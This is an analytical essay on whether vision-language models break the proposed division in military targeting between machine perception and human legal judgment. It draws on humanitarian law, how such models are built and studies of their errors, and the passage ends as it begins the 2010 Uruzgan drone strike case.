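# Vision-language models and the division between machine perception and human judgment in targeting

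## The proposal that machines perceive and humans judge

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide whom or what to attack, carry out the attack and check the result. Armed forces now use software for parts of this process, mostly to go through more video, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than any staff of analysts could review. Many proposals for keeping this acceptable rely on a perception-judgment split, in which machines detect and identify things while humans interpret the context and decide on the use of force.

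A vision-language model (VLM) fits the division badly. It takes images and text together as input and produces text or marks on the image. Given a drone picture of a truck beside a school, a VLM can label the truck, describe what the people around it seem to be doing, apply a written rule supplied with the picture, and give reasons for its answer. Some of that looks like perception and some looks like judgment. This may defeat the division or only require drawing the line elsewhere, depending on its defenders' claims, which rely on military procedure and law.

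### How armed forces choose a target

Militaries use the short form of the targeting cycle for dynamic targeting, when they did not anticipate a target or did not locate it in time to plan for it. This form has six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, target it (decide whether to attack and with what), engage it, and assess the result. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) includes another step, "exploit", between engaging and assessing.

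Planned attacks go through a slower process. In NATO's version, as Sari describes it, staff list candidate targets and check the quality of the intelligence behind each one. They then review whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it fits the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire. Staff rank the targets that pass. The attacking crew must still confirm that what is in front of them is the target on the list. Sari concludes that people select targets by repeatedly applying political, operational and legal filters to a pool of candidates, rather than in a single act.

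Much of targeting is desk work. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), based on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, suggested that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of it. So a good deal of what determines whether a target is struck happens well before anyone considers firing, in work that an outsider would probably describe as finding things.

### Distinction, proportionality, precautions

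Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, apply to every attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, states them briefly in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

The principle of distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and combatants are immune if they are wounded, sick or surrendering. An object counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A tank meets this test almost anywhere, but a civilian vehicle that soldiers have requisitioned for a ride to the front meets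 it only during the ride.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must make this comparison before the attack and include reasonably foreseeable indirect harm.

Precautions are the duties of care owed before and during an attack. The important one here is verification, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective. Sari points out that verification has to come before any weighing of proportionality, since the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. An error in verification therefore affects every later step.

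### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software can enter this process in two roles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, separates them by who carries out the targeting decision. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a human formally takes. It might flag a building in satellite imagery, forecast troop movements or nominate targets. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapon systems.

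Autonomous weapons operate during the execution of a mission, while decision-support systems can be used at almost any stage of the targeting cycle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

That extra human step can be switched off or reduced to passive approval. Blanchard and Bruun use the example of the American Patriot missile system, taken from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, a Patriot operator decides whether to engage the target; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. The same equipment therefore meets the definition of an autonomous weapon in one setting but not in the other. Blanchard and Bruun also describe how a system can become a de facto autonomous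 weapon without a change of setting. People tend to trust automated outputs more than their own deliberation (automation bias), and a fast enough stream of recommendations can lead the operator to approve them passively.

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons divide perception and judgment differently. With decision support, a human judges each target after the machine has found it. With an autonomous weapon, a human judges a category of targets in advance, along with the area and period of operation, and the machine then looks for targets in that category.

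### Who defends the split

The most influential version comes from the ICRC (2021), in its May position on autonomous weapons. Its legal concern is more with people than with objects. The ICRC says that protecting civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight requires "highly contextual, conduct-, intent- and causality-related legal assessments by humans". It argues that people take part in hostilities, surrender and react to wounds in too many ways to standardise in a target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers a strike, and that a person's status can change between the weapon's launch and the strike. It therefore recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest.

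In its 2026 paper, the ICRC comes closest to stating the split outright. It argues that machines can carry out certain technical tasks, but that determining whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, takes human judgment about the particular context. The ICRC gives three examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses protection from attack during the theft if he is stealing them for the enemy, but not if he is stealing them to sell, and the two thefts could look identical. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce similar sensor data to one about to shoulder it.

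The United States has a looser formula. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the phrase. A commentary on the update by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023), stressed that the wording had not changed and described it as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the phrase with recognising the value of human judgment but complained that the department had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities left in 2012.

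The complaint seems fair. The policy covers weapons that, as the directive defines them, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. So "appropriate levels" cannot mean that a human approves every target, and a commander's judgment at activation may be enough. Ekelhof had noted in 2018 that people using this and similar phrases disagreed about their meaning and about whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions or each individual attack.

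Some writers on human-machine cooperation defend a more practical version. Ekelhof argues that these technologies change what people in the targeting process do without replacing them, and that better awareness of the battlefield could even increase human control. She also warns that careless adoption could cause an unacceptable loss of control. CNAS (2021) proposed seven principles for using autonomous functions while preserving human judgment and responsibility over force. Blanchard and Bruun write that decision-support software appeals to users because it relieves them of reviewing raw material by hand and leaves them time for higher-order thinking. They also report broad agreement that the law lets humans rely on machines for parts of their evaluative work within limits, but those limits are unsettled.

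### The argument in three premises

None of these defenders sets the argument out step by step, and they would not all accept the same conclusion from it. What they share can be put like this:

1. **Separability.** Perceiving a scene and judging what may be done about it are separable tasks.
2. **Competence.** Machines do the perceiving well and cannot do the judging.
3. **Weight.** The moral weight of a decision to attack lies in the judging.

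If all three assumptions hold, an armed force can delegate perception to machines without delegating anything morally important, as long as humans still make the judgments. If perception and judgment can't be separated, delegating perception also delegates some judgment, even if humans are formally responsible for it. If machines can judge, reserving judgment for humans needs a justification other than skill.

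The word "cannot" in the competence premise is ambiguous. It could mean that machines judge badly, or that nothing a machine does counts as judging, however good its answers. On the second reading, judging means reaching a conclusion about what may or should be done, for reasons one is accountable for, and a machine is not accountable for anything. The ICRC relies on both readings. Its claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a gesture of surrender is about performance, and evidence could overturn it. No test score could refute its 2021 claim that humans have moral agency and objects do not, however sophisticated the weapon. That second claim also provides much of the support for the weight premise. The ICRC argues there that morally responsible decisions require human deliberation, and that removing the human removes the chance that someone will hold fire even when firing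 would be lawful.

People doubted the premises well before anyone proposed VLMs for this work. Sari breaks target verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and identifying the individual person or object. Questions of fact and law mix throughout. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it when activating a weapon that has yet to find its target. The ICRC disagrees and wants the assessment complete at activation. If Sari is right, an autonomous weapon that finds its own targets already does some of the verifying, and the division between machines that establish facts and humans who apply the law only partly holds.

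In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller challenge the competence premise. They argue that the ICRC's legal case assumes that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law and that human soldiers reliably can, and that neither assumption is obvious. They cite figures attributing nearly half of the civilian casualties of the war in Afghanistan to human misidentification, and 77 percent of American armoured vehicle losses in Operation Desert Storm (27 of 35) to friendly fire. These figures are less damaging to the split than they first appear, because they mostly record failures to see correctly, and the split would give that task to machines anyway. They also don't show how often a machine would have erred in the same situations, and Trabucco and Heller concede that no systematic comparison exists yet.

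Their more useful contribution may be a list of what a soldier or machine must identify to spare a parked civilian truck: that the object is a vehicle, that the vehicle is a truck, that the truck is civilian, and that its load is building supplies and not, say, ammunition. Every item is an act of identification, but the last one also decides whether the truck is a lawful target. It is hard to say at which item perception stops and judgment starts.

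### Why a fixed list of labels made the split look obvious

With the technology most of these writers had in mind, it was easy to say that perception stops where the machine's output stops. Engineers building a conventional object detector choose a list of categories, such as "truck", "tank" and "person", and train the software on images in which people have marked examples of each. The detector's only output for a new video frame is a set of boxes, each with a label from the list and a confidence score. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Sari describes, uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite images, and passes the annotations to human analysts.

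With equipment like that, separability looks like a plain description of the workflow, since the detector draws a box labeled "truck" and a person does the rest. Competence looks just as safe an assumption. Trabucco and Heller quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wrote that such systems "may be able to tell us that something is a human" but not much else. A detector cannot report a surrender if "surrendering" is not on its list of labels, and adding the label would not help much because surrender takes so many forms. The ICRC's 2021 objection to target profiles also depends on how the system works. It applies strongly to weapons that use profiles, but leaves open what to think of a system that works in some other way.

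Machine perception and human judgment were never quite as separate as the proposal suggests. The people who chose "military truck" as a category, and decided which training images belonged in it, made a judgment that every later user inherited. Blanchard and Bruun similarly observe that, for both autonomous weapons and decision support, people may settle generalised target types during design and development, long before deployment. Still, humans made those judgments, and an investigator could at least read the list of categories.

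### Which premises vision-language models put in question

A VLM, which learns from images and text together, has no such list. An analyst can ask whether anyone in the frame is trying to surrender and get back a sentence with reasons. That sentence combines what is visible, what the gesture usually means, and perhaps a rule from the prompt, without separating them for the analyst to check. This most directly challenges the assumption that perception and judgment can be separated. A defender of the split could reply that the tasks remain distinct in principle even when one model performs both, or that the human still judges whether to believe the sentence. The second reply faces the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

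If the proposal is read as a claim about performance, it also raises the question of competence. If a VLM can tell a surrender from an attack, or a load of bricks from a load of shells, then "machines cannot read context" is false as a general statement. The argument must then depend on how often the model is right, under what conditions, and how well it performs against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The premise that machines perceive well also needs checking, because a model that interprets a scene may perceive it less dependably than a detector built for one job.

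Good performance would not refute the premise that the moral weight lies in judging, but it would make the premise harder to apply. Suppose an officer approves a strike because a model described the men by the truck as loading ammunition rather than aid. Applying the premise requires deciding which of the two did the judging: the officer, who accepted the interpretation, or the model, which supplied it but cannot be held accountable.

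## How a vision-language model reads a scene

A conventional object detector doesn't use the meaning of the labels it puts on its boxes. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2022) describes the usual method, in which each category starts as a random set of weights and training adjusts them until they match images of that category. Engineers could rename "truck" to "category 7" and get exactly the same boxes. What people have written about trucks, such as who drives them or what they carry near a front line, has no effect on the output. A VLM ties images to language during training, so that writing can affect its output.

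### From pixels to sentences

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains the common design to students. The software first cuts the image into a grid of square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels each. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for the patch's position. A neural network called the vision encoder then updates every patch's vector using all the others. After this step, the vector for a patch showing a wheel also carries information about the vehicle and the road around it. A distant truck may fill only a patch or two, so its surroundings can contribute a lot to the vectors for those patches.

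Many vision encoders come from contrastive training on images and captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training processes 32,768 pairs at a time, moving each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The captions are text that already accompanied the images online, so nobody labels the images by hand.

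A user can then classify a new image by writing some candidate captions, such as "a photo of a military truck" and "a photo of a civilian truck", and comparing the image with each:

p(i|x) = exp(cos(f(x), g(t_i))/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(f(x), g(t_j))/τ)

Here x is the image and f(x) is the vector the image encoder produces from it. The i-th candidate caption is t_i, and g(t_i) is its vector from the text encoder. The function cos gives the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The exponential function exp makes every score positive, and the sum over j covers all candidate captions. p(i|x) is the probability the model assigns to caption i for this image.

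The remaining symbol, τ, is the temperature, which sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. As *Conformal Predictions for Human Action Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, a very high temperature gives all captions the same probability, and a temperature of zero gives all the probability to the best match. Radford and colleagues' model learned the value during training, but they did not let it fall below 0.01. At 0.01, a difference in cosine of 0.011 makes one caption three times as probable as another. The probabilities add up to 100 percent over whatever captions the user supplied, even if none of them fits the picture.

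CLIP can rank captions but can't write them. To generate sentences, developers connect a vision encoder to a large language model, a network trained on text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The two networks usually work with vectors of different lengths, so a small module called a connector converts the image vectors into the form the language model takes as input. This step can also reduce the number of vectors. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares three open models that each start from 576 patch vectors. LLaVA passes on all 576, Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches and passes on 144, and Idefics2 passes on 64. Some designs keep the image vectors out of the text sequence and feed them in through extra attention layers, the parts of a network that control how much each element draws on the others.

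The language model then generates its answer one token at a time. In Vo's notation, the probability of the whole text is the product of terms p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}, v), where v is the image vectors and each t is a token. So each new token depends on the image and on all the text before it, including the user's question, any document supplied with it, and the answer so far.

Some recent models have no separate vision encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) gives Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL as examples, and concludes that an encoder's main advantage is information about layout, especially for reading text in images. Encoder-free models have no distinct component that does the perceiving.

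Many models also generate some reasoning before they answer. According to *MIRL* (2026), they typically describe the image first and then reason over that description, so they are unlikely to recover anything relevant that the description left out. *MIRL* supports this with an analogy to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The analogy is loose because the image vectors are still available while the model reasons, though they may have less influence by then. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that long chains of reasoning suppress attention to the image and increase hallucination, the description of things that are not there. The written reasoning also may not reflect what produced the answer.

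### Detection without a fixed list, and models that act

Open-vocabulary detectors apply the caption-matching idea to regions of an image. The user types a word and the detector returns boxes around whatever matches it. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), including two from the US Army Research Laboratory, tried this on military vehicles in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*. Their detector, YOLO-World, could locate vehicles of unfamiliar types, but its confidence scores were so low that any ordinary threshold would have removed those detections. So the team gave it the single keyword "vehicle", ignored its scores, cropped the image around each box and asked a VLM to name what the crop showed.

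Finding and naming are separate steps in this pipeline, but machines now do both, and the naming used more than the vehicle's shape. In one degraded image, GPT-4o labelled a tank as a boat. Its stated reasons included "the curved hull and the surrounding water". The weather tests used simulated desert scenes with artificial rain, so the water may also have been a misreading.

Vision-language-action models output movement commands for a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Such a model need not produce a label or description first, so a supervisor may have nothing to check until the machine moves. The instruction may also have less influence than its author expects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test that swapped the instruction for a different one. A model called π0.5 followed the new instruction in 28 percent of episodes and completed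 neither task in 42 percent. The paper attributes such results to training examples in which the scene already reveals the task, so the model can succeed without using the words. The size of the effect depends on how a model is trained, so the figures for π0.5 do not carry over to other systems. The test did not involve weapons, but it gives reason to doubt that a model will follow a written restriction, such as an order to ignore vehicles with a red cross, just because it is in the prompt.

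### The prompt as part of the evidence

Because the label list is open-ended, the user can choose the categories, which only the developer could do with a conventional detector. Radford and colleagues showed how much this choice can affect the results. They had CLIP classify photographs of faces using labels for race and gender, crime-related labels such as "thief", and non-human labels such as "animal". CLIP put 35.0 percent of the children aged three to nine into the crime-related or non-human categories. When the researchers added the label "child" and ran the same model on the same photographs, the figure fell to 4.3 percent.

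CLIP showed a similar weakness with surveillance footage. It chose the right caption for 91.8 percent of the images when the alternatives were clearly different. When the options included a caption that was close but wrong, such as "parking lot with red car" for a lot with a white car, accuracy dropped to 51.1 percent. Later models are much more capable, but the formula still makes the result depend on the options offered. An analyst who offers a model only "fighter" and "civilian" has left out "medic" and "wounded soldier", both of which matter in law.

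Modern VLMs accept much longer prompts, which can change how much the image influences the output. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that worked examples in the prompt shifted attention towards image evidence and helped most with images that contradict what the model learned in training. In a field system, examples that an engineer put in the prompt months earlier could therefore affect how much the model relies on the current image over its training.

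Those expectations, called priors, come largely from text. They fill in what the image does not show, which is often useful, just as a person who sees the front half of a lorry assumes it has a back half. But it is easy to mistake these assumptions for observations. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested how well models estimate the real-world size of objects. Large VLMs given the image beat a language model without it on one set of pictures but not on the other. Much of what looked like measurement could therefore have come from knowing how big such objects usually are.

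Suppose a drone image shows a truck, and the image is three times as likely if the truck is military as if it is civilian. The visual evidence then favours "military truck" by 3 to 1. The probability that the truck is military also depends on the prior, which is how common military trucks are in that place. This example illustrates the logic of combining evidence and does not describe the network's inner computation.

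If 10 percent of the trucks on this road are military, the prior odds that a truck is military are 10 to 90. Multiplying by 3 gives 30 to 90, a probability of 25 percent, so "civilian truck" is the better label. Now suppose the prompt includes an intelligence note that an enemy supply unit is using the road, and the note justifies a prior of 60 percent. The prior odds are then 60 to 40, multiplying by 3 gives 180 to 40, and the probability is 82 percent.

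| Prior that the truck is military | Visual evidence | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 to 1 for military | 25% | Civilian truck |
| 60%, set by the note | 3 to 1 for military | 82% | Military truck |

The pixels are identical in the two cases. If the supply unit left yesterday and nobody updated the note, the model labels a civilian truck as military solely because of the note.

Using a prior is acceptable. A good human analyst would also take the note into account, and a conventional detector has priors too, because its scores partly reflect how often each category appeared in the training images. But developers fix a detector's priors at training, and adding a sentence to a prompt can't change them. The person using a detector also combines its label with the note afterwards, knowing that they are two pieces of evidence. A VLM can combine the note with the image before anyone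 sees a label. An officer who then checks the label "military truck" against the same note would count the note twice and feel more confident for no reason.

This is a problem for the separability premise. The label "military truck" here includes an assessment of how much weight an intelligence report deserves, although it looks like the kind of label that the perception-judgment split assigns to machines. A developer could withhold the report from the model, which would restore some of the division but remove much of the reason for using a VLM.

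### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

The split between perception and reasoning also needs a way to sort mistakes. If a strike goes wrong, investigators will want to know whether the machine failed to see something or drew the wrong conclusion from what it saw. *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry problems, defines perception as identifying the things in a diagram and how they are arranged, and reasoning as working out the answer from them. It also describes how a perception error turns into a reasoning error, when a model misidentifies an element, builds a sound-looking explanation on the mistake, and ends with a wrong number. The boat might be a case of this. The wrong label would be the same whether GPT-4o perceived water that wasn't there and reasoned sensibly from it, or perceived real water and gave it too much weight.

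Researchers can sometimes use extra questions to tell whether a model's error came from perception or reasoning. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) test whether a model saw the evidence by asking it to draw a box around every instance of an object. They test reasoning by replacing the image with a written description. They then compare an original picture with an edited version to see whether the model's answer changes when its boxes do. In one example, they edited the number of legs on a pig. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, drew boxes that matched the edit but still answered with the usual number of legs. Ding and colleagues classify this as a failure to use what the model had seen, a category separate from perception and reasoning failures.

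On a set of counting questions like the one about the pig, the model drew the right number of boxes 28.6 percent of the time but gave the right answer 4.2 percent of the time. It answered every question correctly from the written description, but this is weak evidence of good reasoning because the description stated the count. On ordinary photographs, its answers mostly followed its boxes. The failure appeared when the image contradicted a strong expectation, as an image of an unusual civilian vehicle or a disguised enemy would.

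However, boxes are an imperfect measure of perception. On questions about small objects in large images, another model in the study, InternVL3.5-8B, drew correct boxes for 0.5 percent of the questions at its low-resolution setting. It still answered 52.9 percent correctly, compared with 35.1 percent with no image, so it evidently used information from the image that it could not mark with a box.

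Other researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, to read specific facts from the network's internal vectors. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used probes on miscounted pictures of the same kind. When the model wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe could read the true count partway through the network in 49.8 percent of cases for a smaller Qwen model and 62.5 percent for a larger one. In later layers, the familiar count took over. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model would otherwise have used it.

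*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) comes closer to showing a cause, because it disabled parts of the network. Removing a particular group of attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers that rested on prior knowledge but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of those that rested on the image. On this account, the models answer from the image by default, and a separate mechanism can override it with prior knowledge. The separation may be less clean than the first test implies, since a second version changed up to 40.6 percent of the image-based answers. How often prior knowledge overrides the image also varies. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) found that models often answer from an altered image rather than from stored knowledge, while *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models repeat their answer to a classic visual illusion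 after someone has changed the picture.

Information can also be lost before any override. Li and colleagues found that 40 to 60 percent of an image's nearest neighbours, the images a model represents as most similar to it, changed when the connector projected the image vectors. Wrong answers tended to accompany greater information loss in the image patches at this step. But Qwen2.5-VL lost almost 90 percent of its neighbours and then did better at retrieving pictures of the same bird species, so a large change in the vectors is not always harmful. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a loss at about the same place. Probes could read the positions of points on a chart perfectly from the vision encoder, but less well once the information had passed to the language model.

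In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attribute most of VLMs' failures on visual tasks to the language model. On tasks such as judging depth, the complete models did far worse than a direct readout of their own vision encoders, and sometimes no better than chance. The visual information remained accessible throughout the network, but the language model failed to use it. When the researchers retrained each component separately, retraining the language model helped most. Some loss could still occur at the connector, since information can get harder to read without disappearing. But the results suggest that a better camera or encoder would not fix many errors that appear to be failures of vision.

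Research on how information moves through the network suggests that seeing does not end at a fixed point. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) found that information specific to the image peaks in early layers and then fades, as the model re-encodes it in the tokens of the question. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, likewise found that the question's tokens store information about the whole image. If that is right, the model's record of the scene already depends on what someone asked about it. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, argue that the language model may also correct for the encoder's weaknesses. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that the parts of a picture that drive an answer often lie outside the object in question, so a model might correctly answer "military truck" more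 because of the checkpoint behind the truck than because of the truck itself.

Investigators can sometimes distinguish errors of seeing from errors of reasoning if they have access to the model and time for controlled tests. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorted wrong answers by checking first whether a model recognised the thing in the picture, and then whether it could answer once the question named that thing. Predicting the type of failure and applying the matching remedy raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. But the paper warns that its categories describe how a model behaves under particular tests, and that an error may not have a single identifiable source.

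Most of these studies used small open models and everyday pictures or diagrams, so they don't establish how a larger model would fail on drone footage. Their methods would also be hard to apply during an operation, because an analyst has no edited version of the scene for comparison and may not have access to the model's internal vectors. The analyst could instead run the same image with and without the intelligence note, and a change in the label would show that the note decided it.

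In the truck example, that check would reveal the influence of the stale note. A search for a fault in the model might find nothing, because the model could have correctly read the picture and combined it with the note. The mistake was in the note, and someone still has to find out that the supply unit has left.

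## What context means in a decision to attack

In the truck example, "context" covers the checkpoint behind the truck, the outdated note about a supply unit, and the rule that protects the truck if it carries only bricks. These three kinds of context come from different sources, and whether perception can be separated from judgment depends on which of them a decision needs. Writers who doubt that machines can read context tend not to distinguish them.

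### Three layers

The visible scene is what a sensor picks up around an object, such as a fence, a queue of people, or the direction everyone is running. Background knowledge is what people remember or have recorded, such as what went on in a building last year, who normally drives on a road, or what a radio intercept seemed to mean. Norms and purposes are the rules that give people and objects protected status, the military advantage an attacker expects, and what the commander wants the operation to achieve.

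A decision to attack a single object can depend on what is visible, what is known about it, and what the law says. A camera can show a red cross on a roof, but someone has to know that the cross marks a medical unit and whether the unit is still there. If it is, the law forbids an attack unless the enemy is using the unit for harmful acts outside its medical role, and even then the attacker must normally give a warning first. A bridge may look the same on Monday and Thursday but be a military objective only on Monday, because enemy reinforcements have to cross it that day and will be on the far side by Thursday.

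A conventional detector works only from the image, whereas a vision-language model's prompt can also include the intelligence file, the rules of engagement and the commander's order.

### Why nobody can photograph a combatant

Trucks, spades and rifles are mostly visual kinds, meaning that their members look enough alike for someone who has learned the look to sort new examples. By contrast, a stolen car looks like any other car, because whether it is stolen depends on who took it and whether the owner agreed. The categories that decide whether an attack on a person is lawful also depend more on circumstances than on appearance.

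"Combatant" is a legal status held by members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict. Combatants have to distinguish themselves from civilians, and uniforms do this well enough that the status often seems visible. But military medics and chaplains wear uniforms and are not combatants, soldiers keep their uniforms on after surrendering, and fighters in many recent wars wore no uniform. "Surrendering" means communicating an intention to stop fighting, through a gesture whose meaning depends on convention. Whether someone is "directly participating in hostilities" depends on what their act is likely to cause and whom it is meant to benefit.

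There is a limit to what anyone can learn from a picture alone. Let x be an image and f any procedure that turns images into labels, whether a detector or an experienced analyst. If two men produce the same x and only one of them is a lawful target, f gives both the same label and is wrong about one of them. Suppose that 5 percent of the men who produce this image are lawful targets. The most accurate rule is then to answer "civilian" every time, which is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and no amount of training on such images can improve on it. Improvement requires more information, either a better image in which the men look different or background knowledge c, which makes the procedure f(x, c). Human analysts have always used both, and a VLM can too.

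### A man digging and a soldier on the ground

For civilians, the best-known test is in the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). It does not bind states, but military lawyers argue about it in detail. A civilian loses immunity only while committing an act that meets all three of its criteria:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
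- Direct causation: the act would bring about the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that would.
- Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

Suppose a drone camera shows a man digging beside a road at dusk. If he is clearing a drain, the act falls below the threshold of harm. If he is burying a bomb where army patrols pass, it meets the threshold, and the ICRC treats laying a bomb as a direct cause of the harm. The ICRC considers buying the components or assembling them in a workshop too remote, so a man digging up a box of components to sell to a bomb-maker would probably keep his immunity from attack. If the bomb is meant for a rival smuggler's lorry, the act may directly cause enough harm but lack a belligerent nexus, because the killing would be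 an ordinary crime.

From above, all of these men could look the same. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know what is in the hole, who uses the road and who sent the man. The ICRC adds that nexus depends on the purpose of the act, judged from its circumstances, and not on the man's state of mind. Reading his expression would therefore help little, even if the camera were good enough to show it.

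Some disputes would remain even with complete information. Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer and a critic of the ICRC's guidance, argued that assembling a bomb should count as direct participation. He and the ICRC could agree on every fact about a workshop and still disagree about whether an enemy may attack the people inside. Labelling those people "fighters" settles the disagreement one way, whether an analyst or a model does it. The ICRC also asks attackers to presume that a person is protected in case of doubt, and sensor data cannot determine how much doubt is too much.

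The wounded soldier needs a different test because the criteria for direct participation apply to civilians. An enemy may attack a soldier who is still in the fight without showing that the soldier is doing anything harmful. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave him unable to defend himself, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

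A rifle lying a metre from a wounded man's hand doesn't show whether he can still fight. He may be unable to reach it, or he may be waiting for someone to come closer. If his arm moves towards it, he could be about to fire or about to push it away. The visible scene matters more here than it did with the digging man, because the wounded man's bleeding and his movements over the next minute are good evidence, and a database will rarely add anything. But "unable to defend himself" is a conclusion about what he could do. The treaty also covers anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, which is a standard of care for the observer. A machine that reports "person on the ground, blood, rifle one metre from right hand" leaves someone else to decide whether he can defend himself, while one that reports "threat" has already decided.

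### Whether people see first and judge afterwards

If human perception already contains judgment, the separability premise was false long before VLMs. Norwood Russell Hanson, a philosopher of science, made the classic case that it does in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined two astronomers watching the same dawn. Tycho Brahe believed that the sun circles the earth, and Johannes Kepler believed that the earth moves. The same light reaches their eyes, but on Hanson's account Tycho sees the sun rising and Kepler sees the horizon turning away from it. Hanson called observation "theory-laden", meaning that what people know is part of what they see, not an interpretation they add afterwards.

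"Professional Vision" (1994), by the anthropologist Charles Goodwin, examines how occupations train people to see. One case is the 1992 trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King, a Black motorist. A bystander had filmed the beating, and many viewers saw the tape as plain evidence of brutality. The defence's expert took the jury through it in short segments, using police categories for escalating and de-escalating force. Under those categories, a slight rise of King's body from the ground counted as a sign of aggression. The jury convicted none of the officers. Goodwin's evidence best supports the claim that a profession can gain the authority to say what a recording shows. The verdict doesn't show that the jurors' visual experience changed, since they may have seen the same movements and accepted a new account of them.

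Jerry Fodor argued against Hanson's view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought that perceptual systems work largely independently of a person's beliefs, and he pointed to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows the lines are equal still sees one as longer. In "Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?" (1999), Zenon Pylyshyn limited the claim to "early vision", the stage that works out shapes, surfaces and layout. He accepted that beliefs affect where people look before this stage and how they identify things after it.

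Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl defended a similar position in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016). They reviewed many experiments that seemed to show beliefs or desires changing what people see, and argued that six recurring flaws undermined them. In some experiments, participants guessed what the experimenter wanted. In others, the experimenters measured people's judgments but reported them as perceptions. Many commentators disagreed in responses published with the paper.

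This dispute matters less for targeting than one might expect. Fodor thought perception might deliver everyday categories such as "dog", but "fighter" and "surrendering" are far from those. Identifying someone as either draws on memory and belief, and Pylyshyn placed such identification after early vision. So even if Fodor's side is right, which the illusions make plausible for lines and shapes, the protected stage ends before the labels a strike depends on. A defender of the split can keep the separability premise for reports such as "a person, a long object, a hole in the ground", but not for "insurgent laying a bomb", whether a human or a machine makes the report.

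### Uruzgan, 2010

American crews and analysts went from the first kind of report to the second on 21 February 2010, in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. David Cloud reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (2011), using a transcript of the crew's conversations. A Predator drone crew in Nevada was following three vehicles near a village where an American special forces team was operating. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew typed descriptions. The crew radioed information to the team's commander, who depended on it.

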